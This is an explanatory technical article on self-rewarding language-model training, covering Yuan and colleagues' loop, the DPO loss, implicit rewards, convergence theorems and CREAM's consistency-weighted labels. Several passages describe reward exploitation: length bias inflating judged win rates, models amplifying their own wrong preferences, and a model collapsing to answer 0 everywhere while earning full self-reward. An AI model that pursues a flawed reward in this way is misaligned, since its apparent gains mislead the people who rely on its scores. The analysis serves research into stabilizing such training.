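# Stabilizing self-rewarding training with consistency regularization and decoupled preference pairs

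## How a language model trains on its own judgments

A large language model first learns to continue text. Its developers then train it further so that its answers suit its users. Much of this later training uses comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), long the standard method, developers fit a separate reward model to many such comparisons and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Human comparisons are expensive, and the reward model does not change while the language model improves.

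In self-rewarding training, one model writes several answers to a prompt, ranks them itself instead of relying on an outside scorer, and trains on its own ranking. The resulting model then repeats the process. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) proposed the method in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, hoping that a model whose judgment improves along with its answers could exceed the limit set by human labels. Because nobody checks the model's rankings, training can become unstable. Researchers are still working on this problem, for instance in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (2026).

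### One round of the original method

Yuan and colleagues started from the base version of Llama 2 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters that could continue text but had not been trained to follow instructions. They call this model M0. They trained it on two small sets of seed examples to produce M1.

The answering set contained 3,200 human-written prompts and answers from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations. The judging set contained 1,630 examples, each with a prompt, an answer and scoring instructions, followed by a short justification and a score. Because Open Assistant includes human rankings but no written justifications, the team had a model fine-tuned on the answering set write the evaluations, and kept those whose scores ranked the answers in the same order as the humans had.

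From M1 onwards the loop runs like this:

1. A separate, fixed model (Llama 2-Chat 70B) writes new prompts, working from eight examples.
2. M1 samples four answers to each prompt.
3. M1 scores every answer out of five, three times over, and the average counts.
4. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. Together they form a preference pair. If the scores tie, the prompt yields no pair.
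5. M1 trains on the pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a loss that favours the chosen answer over the rejected one. The result is M2.

M2 then makes the pairs that train M3. The first pass produced 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942.

The scoring prompt in step 3 is additive. An answer earns one point for being relevant, another for covering a substantial part of the question, and another for answering its basic elements usefully. It earns a fourth point if it is clear, comprehensive, well organized and written as an AI assistant would write it, and a fifth if it fits the question perfectly and reflects expert knowledge. None of the five criteria explicitly covers correctness. The model's scores agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of answer pairs with this prompt, compared with 26.6% when the same model used an earlier prompt that described five grades and told it to pick one.

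Two side experiments show which parts of the recipe matter. When the team left out the judging set, the model often ignored the scoring format and its scores clustered at 4, so the first pass yielded only 541 usable pairs. The team also tried dropping the rejected answers and fine-tuning on 11,254 answers that the model had given full marks. This produced no gain (29% wins against 30% for the model fine-tuned on the answering set alone). The model seems to learn from the contrast between a better and a worse answer.

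### What the loop achieved on Llama 2 70B

The main results date from January 2024, and newer models have long since overtaken every system in the comparison.

| Measure | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Average answer length on AlpacaEval | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Agreement with human rankings, as judge | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| MT-Bench: humanities, extraction, STEM, roleplay, writing (out of 10) | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |
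| MT-Bench: maths, code, reasoning (out of 10) | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 60.27% | 59.29% | 57.70% |

AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 prompts, and GPT-4 judges whether the tested model's answer is better than GPT-4 Turbo's. M3 had a higher win rate than Claude 2 (17.19%) and Gemini Pro (16.85%). When GPT-4 compared M3 with M2 directly, M3 won on 47.7% of prompts and lost on 12.5%. The authors also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written which, and saw the same trend.

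Some of the gain may come from longer answers. M3's answers were 2.3 times as long as M1's, and automatic judges tend to favour long answers, as the authors acknowledge. Later papers therefore often report a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts the AlpacaEval figure to remove that preference.

Most of the improvement in judging came before the self-rewarding loop began. Fine-tuning on the judging set raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%, and two rounds of self-rewarding added three points. The test used answers written by people, whereas the judge in the loop compares four samples from a single model. Those samples are probably closer in quality and so harder to rank, though picking only the best and worst of the four makes the task somewhat easier. The test's error rate of about one pair in five is therefore only a rough guide to the labels M2 and M3 learned from. After M1, nothing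 in the loop trains the judging skill directly. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds this training by having the model also judge its own judgments.

The results were weakest in mathematics. GSM8K accuracy fell in both rounds, although M3 scored slightly above the untrained base model (56.80%). The MT-Bench score for mathematics, code and reasoning rose, but it started low and rose less than the score for the other categories. On AlpacaEval, the win rate for mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve. Yuan and colleagues attributed this to their seed prompts, which contain few reasoning tasks, and concluded that the method mostly helps a model make better use of what it already knows. They ran the loop on one model, stopped at M3 and called the results preliminary.

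### The DPO loss and its gradient

The training step comes from *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023). Let $x$ be a prompt and $y$ an answer. A language model assigns the answer a probability $\pi(y\mid x)$, the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens (words or pieces of words). This product is tiny for a long answer, so the formulas use its logarithm. In them, $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a fixed model against which DPO measures change.

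RLHF looks for the model that earns the highest expected reward $r(x,y)$, minus a penalty for drifting away from the reference model. A number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution $\pi^*$:

$$Z(x)\,\pi^*(y\mid x)=e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

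$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The two models' probabilities therefore determine the reward, except for the $Z(x)$ term. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which is far too many terms to compute, but it is the same for any two answers to one prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. DPO needs only this difference, because it assumes the Bradley–Terry model of preference, in which a judge prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

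The rest follows by substitution. Define an answer's implicit reward as its log-probability under the trained model minus its log-probability under the reference model,

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x),$$

and the margin of a pair as $m=\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)$, with $y_w$ the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. (Rafailov and colleagues include the factor $\beta$ in the implicit reward; leaving it outside changes no ranking.) The DPO loss, averaged over a dataset $\mathcal D$ of preference pairs, is then

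$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb E_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal D}\big[\log\sigma(\beta m)\big].$$

This example uses one preference pair with invented log-probabilities and $\beta=0.1$, the value in Yuan's experiments. The chosen answer has a log-probability of −66 under the reference model and −62 under the trained one, so its implicit reward is +4. The rejected answer has gone from −54 to −60, so its implicit reward is −6. The margin $m$ is therefore 10, which gives $\beta m=1$, $\sigma(1)\approx0.731$ and a loss of $-\log 0.731\approx0.313$. If training started from the reference model, the margin was initially zero and the loss was $-\log 0.5\approx0.693$, so training has cut the loss by more than half.

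How strongly a pair pulls on the parameters depends on the gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb E_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The symbol $\nabla_\theta$ stands for the direction in parameter space that raises a quantity fastest. Training moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss, so the inner bracket raises the chosen answer's probability and lowers the rejected answer's. If the two answers are nearly the same, the bracket's two terms nearly cancel and the model learns almost nothing from the pair.

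The factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ is a weight that is large when the model's implicit reward contradicts the label and small when the two agree. In the example it equals 0.269. If the label was wrong and the two answers should be swapped, swapping them changes the margin to −10, the loss to 1.313 and the weight to 0.731. The gradient from the same two answers is then 2.7 times as large and points in the opposite direction. Rafailov and colleagues found that the weight is important, because a version without it could make the model degenerate. But the weight is useful only if the label is right. DPO cannot distinguish a pair that the model has yet to learn from a pair with a wrong label.

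### Two ways to score an answer

Yuan's method uses a prompted judge (also called LLM-as-a-Judge), where the model reads an answer together with written instructions and replies with a score. The DPO algebra offers an alternative that needs no judging prompt, because a preference-trained model already defines an implicit reward for any answer. The score is the difference between the log-probabilities that the trained model and the reference model assign to the answer.

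This score measures how training has changed an answer's probability, rather than the probability itself. In the worked example, the rejected answer is still more probable under the trained model (−60 against −62), but the implicit reward is higher for the chosen one. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical analysis, scores answers by plain log-probability and would rank the rejected answer higher. The implicit reward also needs two distinct models, because comparing a model with itself gives every answer a score of zero.

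Papers on models of around 7 billion parameters tend to use the implicit reward, because small models perform badly with the judging prompt. In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) ran the self-rewarding loop with each method on a small Llama-3 model and averaged its accuracy over five benchmarks of science, common sense and school maths. Before the loop, the model scored 80.24%. With the implicit reward, it scored 80.99% after one round and 80.71% after two; with the prompted judge, it scored 77.62% and then 77.17%. On GSM8K, however, the prompted judge gave slightly higher accuracy in both rounds.

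Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, found a bigger gap. Their 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model started with a length-controlled win rate of 18.20%. After two rounds, it reached 27.55% with the implicit reward and 21.80% with the prompted judge. They suspect that whole-number scores from 0 to 5 are too coarse to separate answers that are all fairly good.

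The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the implicit reward, though, because their method also penalizes long answers and mixes preference pairs from the model's earlier DPO training into the new data. On their other model, the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr, the implicit reward alone reached 13.32% after one round, less than the prompted judge's 15.36%. Adding just the length penalty raised it to 18.88%. Without the penalty, the chosen answers averaged 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. Much of the advantage on that model therefore came from correcting the implicit reward's bias toward long answers.

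Judging ability also depends on training, so a small model that is trained well to judge may do well enough. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a prompted judge with models as small as 3 billion parameters, after fine-tuning them on 1,871 judging examples in which GPT-4o's scores matched the human ranking. Yuan's 70-billion-parameter model needed judging examples too.

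Chen and colleagues tested the implicit reward on 500 pairs of answers written by their own model. It agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of them, compared with 62.4% for a separate reward model trained on the same preference data. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) reports the opposite order: across a range of datasets, with models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, the implicit reward consistently did worse than an explicit reward model. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) looks for the cause of such gaps in generalization. The two comparisons are compatible if the implicit reward works best on text like the model's own, which is the only kind it scores in the loop. Even on that text, it disagreed with GPT-4o on about three pairs in ten. The implicit reward also depends on earlier training. Chen and colleagues start with a model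 already trained with DPO on preference labels from outside the loop, and warn that a poorly trained implicit reward can make the whole process collapse.

### Where the loop can fail

The model can mislabel a pair by ranking the worse answer higher or by picking a winner between two equally good answers, and DPO then treats that label as certain. CREAM (Wang and colleagues) softens the labels according to how far successive models agree on the ranking. A correct label can still be useless if the chosen and rejected answers have become so alike that their gradients cancel. Temporal Self-Rewarding (Wang and colleagues) keeps them apart by taking rejected answers from an older model and chosen ones from a newer one. In a long mathematical solution, a single judgment of the whole may be too coarse to find the line where the reasoning went wrong, so *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*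 (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has the model judge one reasoning step at a time.

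## Whether labelling errors fade or build up over rounds

CREAM, Temporal Self-Rewarding and Process-based Self-Rewarding would be unnecessary if the plain loop corrected its own labelling errors. One theoretical result shows that the loop converges, and another shows that the influence of a poor initial model fades exponentially with the number of rounds. Neither result depends on whether any answer is correct, so they don't show that the loop corrects its errors. This helps to explain why measured performance can still fall.

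### Alternating between labelling and fitting

In CREAM, Wang and colleagues treat iterative preference training as the minimization of one loss over two unknowns, the model's parameters $\theta$ and a labelling function $z$:

$$\mathcal L(\theta,z)=\mathcal L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)+\mathbb E\big[-z\log\sigma(\beta m_\theta)-(1-z)\log\sigma(-\beta m_\theta)\big]$$

The first term measures how well the model fits a set of example answers. The second is the DPO loss, averaged over pairs of answers $y$ and $y'$ that the current model wrote. The label $z$ is 1 if $y$ counts as better and 0 if $y'$ does, and $m_\theta$ is the margin of $y$ over $y'$. (The original formula omits $\beta$.) With human labels, $z$ comes from outside. In self-rewarding training it comes from the model, and each round has two steps:

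1. **Labelling.** Keep the parameters $\theta_t$ fixed and give each pair the label with the smaller loss.
2. **Learning.** Keep those labels fixed and find the parameters $\theta_{t+1}$ that minimize the loss.

The labelling step picks the label with the smaller loss, which is always the one that matches the model's current preference, even when the other answer is better. In the earlier worked example, with a margin of 10 and $\beta=0.1$, the loss was 0.313 for one label and 1.313 for the opposite label. The two losses always differ by $\beta$ times the size of the margin, so the more strongly the model prefers an answer, the more labelling the other one as better increases the loss.

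CREAM's Theorem 3.1 is that this procedure converges, provided that the learning step has a solution and the first loss term is never negative. The proof is short. Relabelling cannot raise the loss, because the labelling step picks the cheapest labels. Refitting cannot raise it either, because the learning step picks the best parameters for those labels:

$$\mathcal L(\theta_t,z_t)\;\ge\;\mathcal L(\theta_t,z_{t+1})\;\ge\;\mathcal L(\theta_{t+1},z_{t+1})$$

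The loss therefore never rises, and it cannot go below zero because neither term is negative, so it must approach a limit. (The published proof has "upper bounded by 0", which appears to be a slip for a lower bound.)

That limit is a value of the loss, and the proof does not show that the parameters settle. The proof also does not assume that any label is correct, so it would work equally well for a model that began by preferring the worse answer in every pair. Wang and colleagues compare their procedure to expectation-maximization, which alternates between filling in missing data and refitting a model to them. That method can also settle on a poor solution after a bad start.

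The proof also has a technical gap because it treats the loss as the same function in every round. Strictly, it covers only a fixed set of answers, but the model writes new answers each round, and in CREAM's experiments it also gets new prompts. The loss on the new pairs can therefore start higher than the loss on the old pairs ended.

Another example with invented numbers shows how a model can reinforce its own mistake. Suppose it has written one right and one wrong answer to a sum, and the wrong answer has an implicit reward 2 points higher. With $\beta=0.1$, the loss is 0.598 if the wrong answer is labelled as better and 0.798 if the right one is. The label with the lower loss is used, so the wrong answer becomes the chosen one. If training then widens the margin to 10, and to 30 a round later, the loss falls to 0.313 and then to 0.049. The model appears to be improving by this measure,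 although the loss for the correct label has risen to 3.049.

DPO gives extra weight to pairs whose label contradicts the implicit reward, but this doesn't help here, because a label taken from that reward cannot contradict it when training begins. Wang and colleagues stress that self-made labels are not guaranteed to be accurate, and they do not claim that the theorem makes them reliable. In their tests, the models ranked at most 70% of pairs correctly.

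### A guarantee about confidence

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* makes the stronger claim that repeated rounds can overcome a poor initial model. Let $\pi_0$ be the model before the first round and $\pi_t$ the model after $t$ rounds. The self-reward is the plain log-probability under the current model, $r_t(y\mid x)=\log\pi_t(y\mid x)$, rather than a prompted judge's score or CREAM's implicit reward. For each pair of answers, the training step fits the change in their relative log-probability to the difference in their self-rewards, instead of labelling one answer as chosen.

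The reward comes from Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), who call it "stylized" in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. They use *sharpening* to mean any training that shifts a model towards answers with a high self-reward. They argue that a model cannot gain information by training on its own output, but that it may recognize a good answer more easily than it can produce one. Sharpening would make such answers easier to produce.

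If the training step finds its exact solution, the new probabilities are

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_t(y\mid x)^{1+1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta=1$, for example, the update squares every probability and rescales the results to sum to one. The most probable answer becomes more probable, and the ranking of the answers stays the same.

The analysis follows a quantity called the policy condition number,

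$$\kappa_t=\mathbb E_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*\mid x)}\right],$$

where $y_t^*$ is the model's own most probable answer to prompt $x$. A model that is certain of every answer has $\kappa=1$. If its top answer to every prompt has a probability of 1%, then $\kappa=100$. The paper calls $y_t^*$ the "optimal" response, but it need not be correct.

**One round.** The first theorem is a lower bound on how often a single update fails. Failure means that the new model gives its top answer a probability of at most one half:

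$$\Pr_x\left[\pi_1(y_1^*\mid x)\le\tfrac12\right]\gtrsim\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0\log|\Pi|}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training can choose from, and $\gtrsim$ omits constants and logarithmic factors. One half is a natural threshold because a model that picks the most probable token at every step always finds an answer with a probability above one half, but may miss a less probable one.

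The bound describes a worst case. Its proof constructs a problem in which most prompts are uninformative and the rest have many possible answers, one of them about twice as likely as each of the others. With too few samples, no algorithm can reliably find that answer. However, the proof concerns the probability that the new model gives to the *initial* model's most likely answer, whereas the theorem concerns the probability of the new model's own most likely answer. The theorem doesn't follow from this proof, because a model that put all its probability on an arbitrary answer would satisfy the theorem's condition but would usually give the initial model's most likely answer no probability.

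$\kappa_0$ is very large for long answers. If the most likely token has a probability of at most 0.9 at each of 200 steps, no complete answer has a probability above about $7\times10^{-10}$, so $\kappa_0$ exceeds one billion. By comparison, Yuan and colleagues trained on a few thousand pairs per round.

**Many rounds.** The main theorem is an upper bound on failure after $T$ rounds, each with $n$ new examples:

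$$\Pr_x\left[\pi_T(y_T^*\mid x)\le1-\delta\right]\lesssim\frac{1}{\gamma\delta\sqrt n}\Big[\sqrt{1/c}+\sqrt{\kappa_0\,q^{\,T-1}}\Big],\qquad q=\frac{1}{1+\sqrt{nc}}$$

With $\delta=0.1$, failure means the top answer has a probability of at most 90%. The constant $c$ is the lowest probability the model gives its top answer on any prompt in any round, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top answer and the runner-up. Both must be positive. The theorem also requires the set of available models to contain the exact solution of the update, and $\beta$ to be no larger than about $1/\sqrt n$.

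The bound on the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so using four times as many examples halves it. The initial model appears only in the second term in the brackets, which shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. This is the basis for the claim that the loop overcomes a poor initial model.

Further rounds can at most halve the bound from the first round. Since $c$ covers the initial model too, $\kappa_0$ cannot exceed $1/c$, so the second term cannot exceed the first. Suppose $c=0.01$, $n=10{,}000$ and $\kappa_0$ has its largest possible value, 100. The bracket is then 20 after one round, 13.0 after two and 10.9 after three, and it never falls below 10.

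The paper also covers linear softmax models, which score each answer by a weighted sum of $d$ fixed features and turn the scores into probabilities. The set of such models is infinite, so a factor of $(d\log(nB/d\rho))^{3/2}$ replaces $\log|\Pi|$, where $B$ limits the size of the weights and $\rho$ is the allowed chance that the guarantee fails. If most of the variation lies in a few directions, a power of $\log n$ replaces the dependence on $d$. Today's language models use the Transformer architecture and learn their features during training. The paper leaves the extension to Transformers as an open problem.

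### What fades is the initial model's uncertainty

The theorem measures the initial model only by $\kappa_0$, which is its lack of confidence. Its mistakes are a separate matter. Take a prompt with two possible answers, where the model gives the wrong one a probability of 0.6 and the right one 0.4. With $\beta=1$, the exact update produces the following:

| Rounds completed | Wrong answer | Right answer | $\kappa$ |
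|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 1.04 |

The condition number improves in every round as the right answer's probability shrinks toward zero. The theorem's limit on $\beta$ speeds this up. With 10,000 examples, $\beta$ would be around 0.01, and one exact update would remove almost all of the right answer's probability. The proof is consistent with this, since it bounds each round's failures by showing that the new model concentrates on the *previous* model's top answer.

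The guarantee in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* still holds when the model amplifies its own bias, as the table shows. The theorem therefore doesn't support the paper's presentation of the result as a safeguard against a flawed model doing this. The paper does acknowledge that the early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference".

Confidence is useful only under the further assumption, stated by Huang and colleagues, that the most likely answer contains useful hidden knowledge. They found some evidence for this. On the MATH benchmark, correct solutions from Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, had noticeably higher log-probabilities than incorrect ones. Across seven models and six tasks, picking the most probable of 50 samples often beat choosing the most probable token at each step.

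A biased judge violates this assumption. For example, if a judge consistently overrates long answers, a high self-reward no longer indicates quality. The formal conditions on $c$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ can all still hold, in which case the theorem would guarantee growing confidence in the answers the bias favours.

### Why accuracy can rise first and then fall

Sharpening can raise average accuracy while making some errors permanent. Suppose a model answers 100 questions like the one in the table, and the answer it gives with probability 0.6 is right on 70 of them and wrong on 30. Sampled answers are correct 54% of the time at first (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4). As the model sharpens, accuracy rises towards 70% and stays there, because the model consistently gets the other 30 questions wrong.

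This simple picture explains early gains and a plateau, but not a decline like the one Wang and colleagues measured over six rounds of unregularized training. Accuracy can fall below its plateau only if something changes which answer ranks highest.

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning on maths problems with rewards from the model itself. They excluded general-purpose self-rewarding like Yuan's, so their results are indirect evidence here. One such reward, majority voting, favours the final answer the model gives most often. They prove that training on it leads to the initial majority answer, right or wrong, as long as that answer stays the majority and every update increases its share. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar result.

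They also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small Alibaba model, on 25 problems one at a time. The reward was the average log-probability per token, which is close to the reward in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*. The model's answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training strengthened the model's initial preference.

On a full training set, accuracy under majority-vote training at first rose as it did with training on the true answers, then fell while the vote reward kept rising. He et al. tuned four training settings across five kinds of self-made reward, and nearly every configuration eventually got worse. The most stable one lasted about 1,000 steps. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) cites several other studies with the same pattern.

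Bias in the reward is one likely cause. One of the five rewards was the answer's probability, which gives the same ranking as log-probability. Every extra token lowers that probability, and the model drifted towards overly short answers. Rewards that averaged confidence over tokens led to repetitive text instead.

Another likely cause is that the model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so a habit learned on some questions can spread to others. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes an extreme case, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on majority votes for science questions. By step 846, its final answer to every question was 0. In one case its reasoning reached the correct figure, 68.4 grams of sucrose, but it still answered 0. Every sample agreed, so the answer earned full reward. Zero was presumably not the original majority answer to most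 of these questions. If so, the majority answers changed during training, which He's theorem assumes cannot happen.

Shared parameters can also help. He et al. trained their model separately on six problems for which the highest-reward answer was mostly wrong, then tested it on two others. Its answers to both changed from wrong to right, so a wrong label on one problem doesn't always make the model worse on others.

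Whether labelling errors fade or build up may depend largely on whether they have something in common. If three labels in ten were wrong at random and every pair had equal influence, the seven correct ones would outweigh them, and training would still favour better answers on average. If the three wrong labels all favoured longer answers, they would consistently push the model towards length, and the next round's judge would probably inherit that preference. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) analyses majority-vote training similarly, by examining whether the errors across a batch of examples have a shared component. According to the paper, it is still unsettled when training without labels works.

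## Weighting labels by how far successive models agree

CREAM (Consistency Regularized Self-Rewarding Language Model), which Wang and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2025, addresses the problem of confident labels on answers of about equal quality. *PLC-DPO* (2026), a paper on unreliable preference data, explains that in plain DPO, errors from tied pairs or reversed labels feed directly into the gradient. CREAM therefore estimates how unreliable the labels are and trains with correspondingly less confidence.

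CREAM makes this estimate by comparing rankings. If several reward models scored two nearly equal answers, some would probably prefer one and some the other, so their disagreement would be a sign that the label is doubtful. Self-rewarding training has no outside reward models, but it produces a new model every round, so CREAM compares the current model's ranking with the previous model's. Wang and colleagues expect random noise in training to flip the preference between two equal answers from round to round, while a preference based on a real difference should stay the same.

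Weighting labels by agreement can catch random errors, but not a bias that both models share. If both overrate long answers, they will agree on the wrong label. The two models are also far from independent, because after the first round each has trained on labels from its predecessor. Wang and colleagues argue that agreement should rarely be very low because the models are similar, but this similarity also makes high agreement weak evidence that the labels are right.

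### One round, step by step

In CREAM, M0 is the initial model and M1 is the same model after fine-tuning on about 3,400 human-written examples. The first self-rewarding round turns M1 into M2, and the second turns M2 into M3. With $M_t$ for the current model and $\pi_t$ for the probabilities it assigns, a round runs like this:

1. $M_t$ writes five answers to each prompt.
2. $M_t$ scores each answer by its implicit reward, $\log\pi_t(y\mid x)-\log\pi_0(y\mid x)$. The reference model is M0 in every round.
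3. The previous model scores the same answers in the same way, by $\log\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)-\log\pi_0(y\mid x)$. (The first round is an exception.)
4. Each set of scores gives a ranking. Kendall's tau, a standard measure of rank correlation, compares the two rankings for each prompt.
5. The algorithm rescales each tau to $(\tau+1)/2$, which runs from 0 to 1, and averages over all prompts. The average is the consistency rate $C$.
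6. The answer that $M_t$ ranks highest becomes the chosen one and the answer it ranks lowest becomes the rejected one. The previous model has no say in this.
7. $M_t$ trains on every pair in both directions, with weight $C$ on the pair as labelled and weight $1-C$ on the pair reversed. The result is $M_{t+1}$.

For one pair with margin $m$, the loss in step 7 is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{CREAM}}=-\,C\log\sigma(\beta m)-(1-C)\log\sigma(-\beta m).$$

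Compared with the plain loop, the only extra work is the scoring by the previous model.

Kendall's tau looks at every pair of answers and asks whether the two rankings put them in the same order. It is the number of pairs on which they agree, minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total. Suppose the current model ranks five answers ABCDE and the previous model ranks them BACED. Five answers form ten pairs. The rankings disagree about A and B and about D and E, and agree on the other eight pairs, so

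$$\tau=\frac{8-2}{10}=0.6,\qquad \frac{\tau+1}{2}=0.8.$$

If there are no ties, the rescaled value is the share of pairs that both models put in the same order. Two unrelated rankings would score 0.5 on average.

### What the consistency rate leaves out

In this example, the current model trains on A as the chosen answer and E as the rejected one. The previous model also ranks A above E, so the two models agree on this label. The rate is only 0.8 because they disagree about answers next to each other in the ranking. Those answers are the hardest to separate, and they never form a training pair here. $C$ therefore probably understates how far the models agree on the pairs used for training.

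The averaging in step 5 creates a bigger gap between the motivation and the algorithm. The stated aim was to learn less from doubtful pairs, but the algorithm lowers confidence by the same amount for every pair. Suppose the two models rank the answers to one prompt identically but agree on only half the pairs for another. Both prompts then get the average, 0.75.

Wang and colleagues' released code can also compute a separate rate for each prompt. They prefer the average across prompts because it is less noisy, and it did better in their tests. With only five answers, the rate for one prompt is very rough. If both rankings were random, it would have a standard deviation of about 0.2 around its mean of 0.5. They also regard inconsistency as a sign of the model's uncertainty rather than a property of particular data. On that view, a single number per round makes sense, but it cannot be used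 to identify the ties.

### The penalty behind the loss

Wang and colleagues derive their loss from a penalty on confident preferences. For one pair, the penalty is the DPO loss for the label plus the DPO loss for the opposite label:

$$R(m)=-\log\sigma(\beta m)-\log\sigma(-\beta m)$$

The original formula leaves out $\beta$, as the paper's other formulas do. $R$ is smallest, about 1.386, when the margin $m$ is zero. It rises to 1.627 when $\beta m$ is 1 and to 3.097 when $\beta m$ is 3, and negative margins of the same size give the same values. $R$ therefore penalizes any strong preference, whichever answer the model favours.

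Their Lemma 3.2 expresses this as a distance from indifference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the trained model prefers the chosen answer with probability $\sigma(\beta m)$ and the rejected one with probability $\sigma(-\beta m)$. Call this pair of probabilities $P_\theta$, and let $u$ be an even split between the two answers. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only if they are identical, is

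$$\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,P_\theta)=\tfrac12\log\frac{1/2}{\sigma(\beta m)}+\tfrac12\log\frac{1/2}{\sigma(-\beta m)}=\tfrac12R(m)-\log2.$$

So $R$ equals twice the divergence plus a constant. The published lemma omits the constant, but this doesn't affect training because a constant has no gradient. The formula doesn't depend on answer quality, so the penalty applies just as strongly to a pair where one answer is plainly better, although Wang and colleagues describe it as acting on answers of similar quality.

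Theorem 3.3 turns the penalty into a softened label. Write $\ell(m)=-\log\sigma(\beta m)$ for the ordinary DPO loss on a pair, and let $\lambda$ set the strength of the penalty. Then

$$\ell(m)+\lambda R(m)=(1+\lambda)\,\ell(m)+\lambda\,\ell(-m).$$

The two weights add up to $1+2\lambda$. Dividing by that sum does not move the minimum, and gives

$$C_\lambda\,\ell(m)+(1-C_\lambda)\,\ell(-m),\qquad C_\lambda=\frac{1+\lambda}{1+2\lambda}.$$

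This has the same form as the loss in step 7. A penalty strength of one third, for instance, gives a weight of 0.8 on the label and 0.2 on its reverse. With no penalty the weight is 1 and the loss is plain DPO. (The paper's text gives the weight as 0 in that case, and its proof swaps $C_\lambda$ and $1-C_\lambda$, but the formula in the theorem is correct.)

### Why training aims at a finite margin

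The labelled pair pushes the margin up with weight $C\,(1-\sigma(\beta m))$, and its reversed copy pushes the margin down with weight $(1-C)\,\sigma(\beta m)$. The difference between the two is $C-\sigma(\beta m)$, so the gradient for one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{CREAM}}=-\beta\,\big(C-\sigma(\beta m)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big).$$

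The push disappears when $\sigma(\beta m)=C$. Solving for the margin gives the target

$$m^*=\frac1\beta\ln\frac{C}{1-C}.$$

*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) derives the same expression for ordinary DPO, with the probability that the first answer is preferred in place of $C$. With $\beta=0.1$, which CREAM uses too, the targets are:

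| Consistency rate $C$ | Target for $\beta m$ | Target margin $m^*$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 4.1 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 13.9 |
| 0.92 | 2.44 | 24.4 |
| 1 (plain DPO) | unlimited | unlimited |

When the labels are certain, plain DPO has no target margin because its weight, $1-\sigma(\beta m)$, shrinks as the margin $m$ grows but never reaches zero. A wider margin therefore always lowers the loss. The parameter $\beta$ is supposed to limit how far the model drifts from the reference model, but no positive value of $\beta$ gives the margin a stopping point.

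The pair from the earlier worked example had a margin of 10, which plain DPO widens with a weight of 0.269 and CREAM with $C=0.8$ widens with a weight of 0.069. If the margin reached 30, plain DPO would still widen it, with a weight of 0.047, but CREAM's weight would be −0.153, so training would narrow it. Between margins of 10 and 30, the plain loss falls from 0.313 to 0.049, while CREAM's rises from 0.513 to 0.649.

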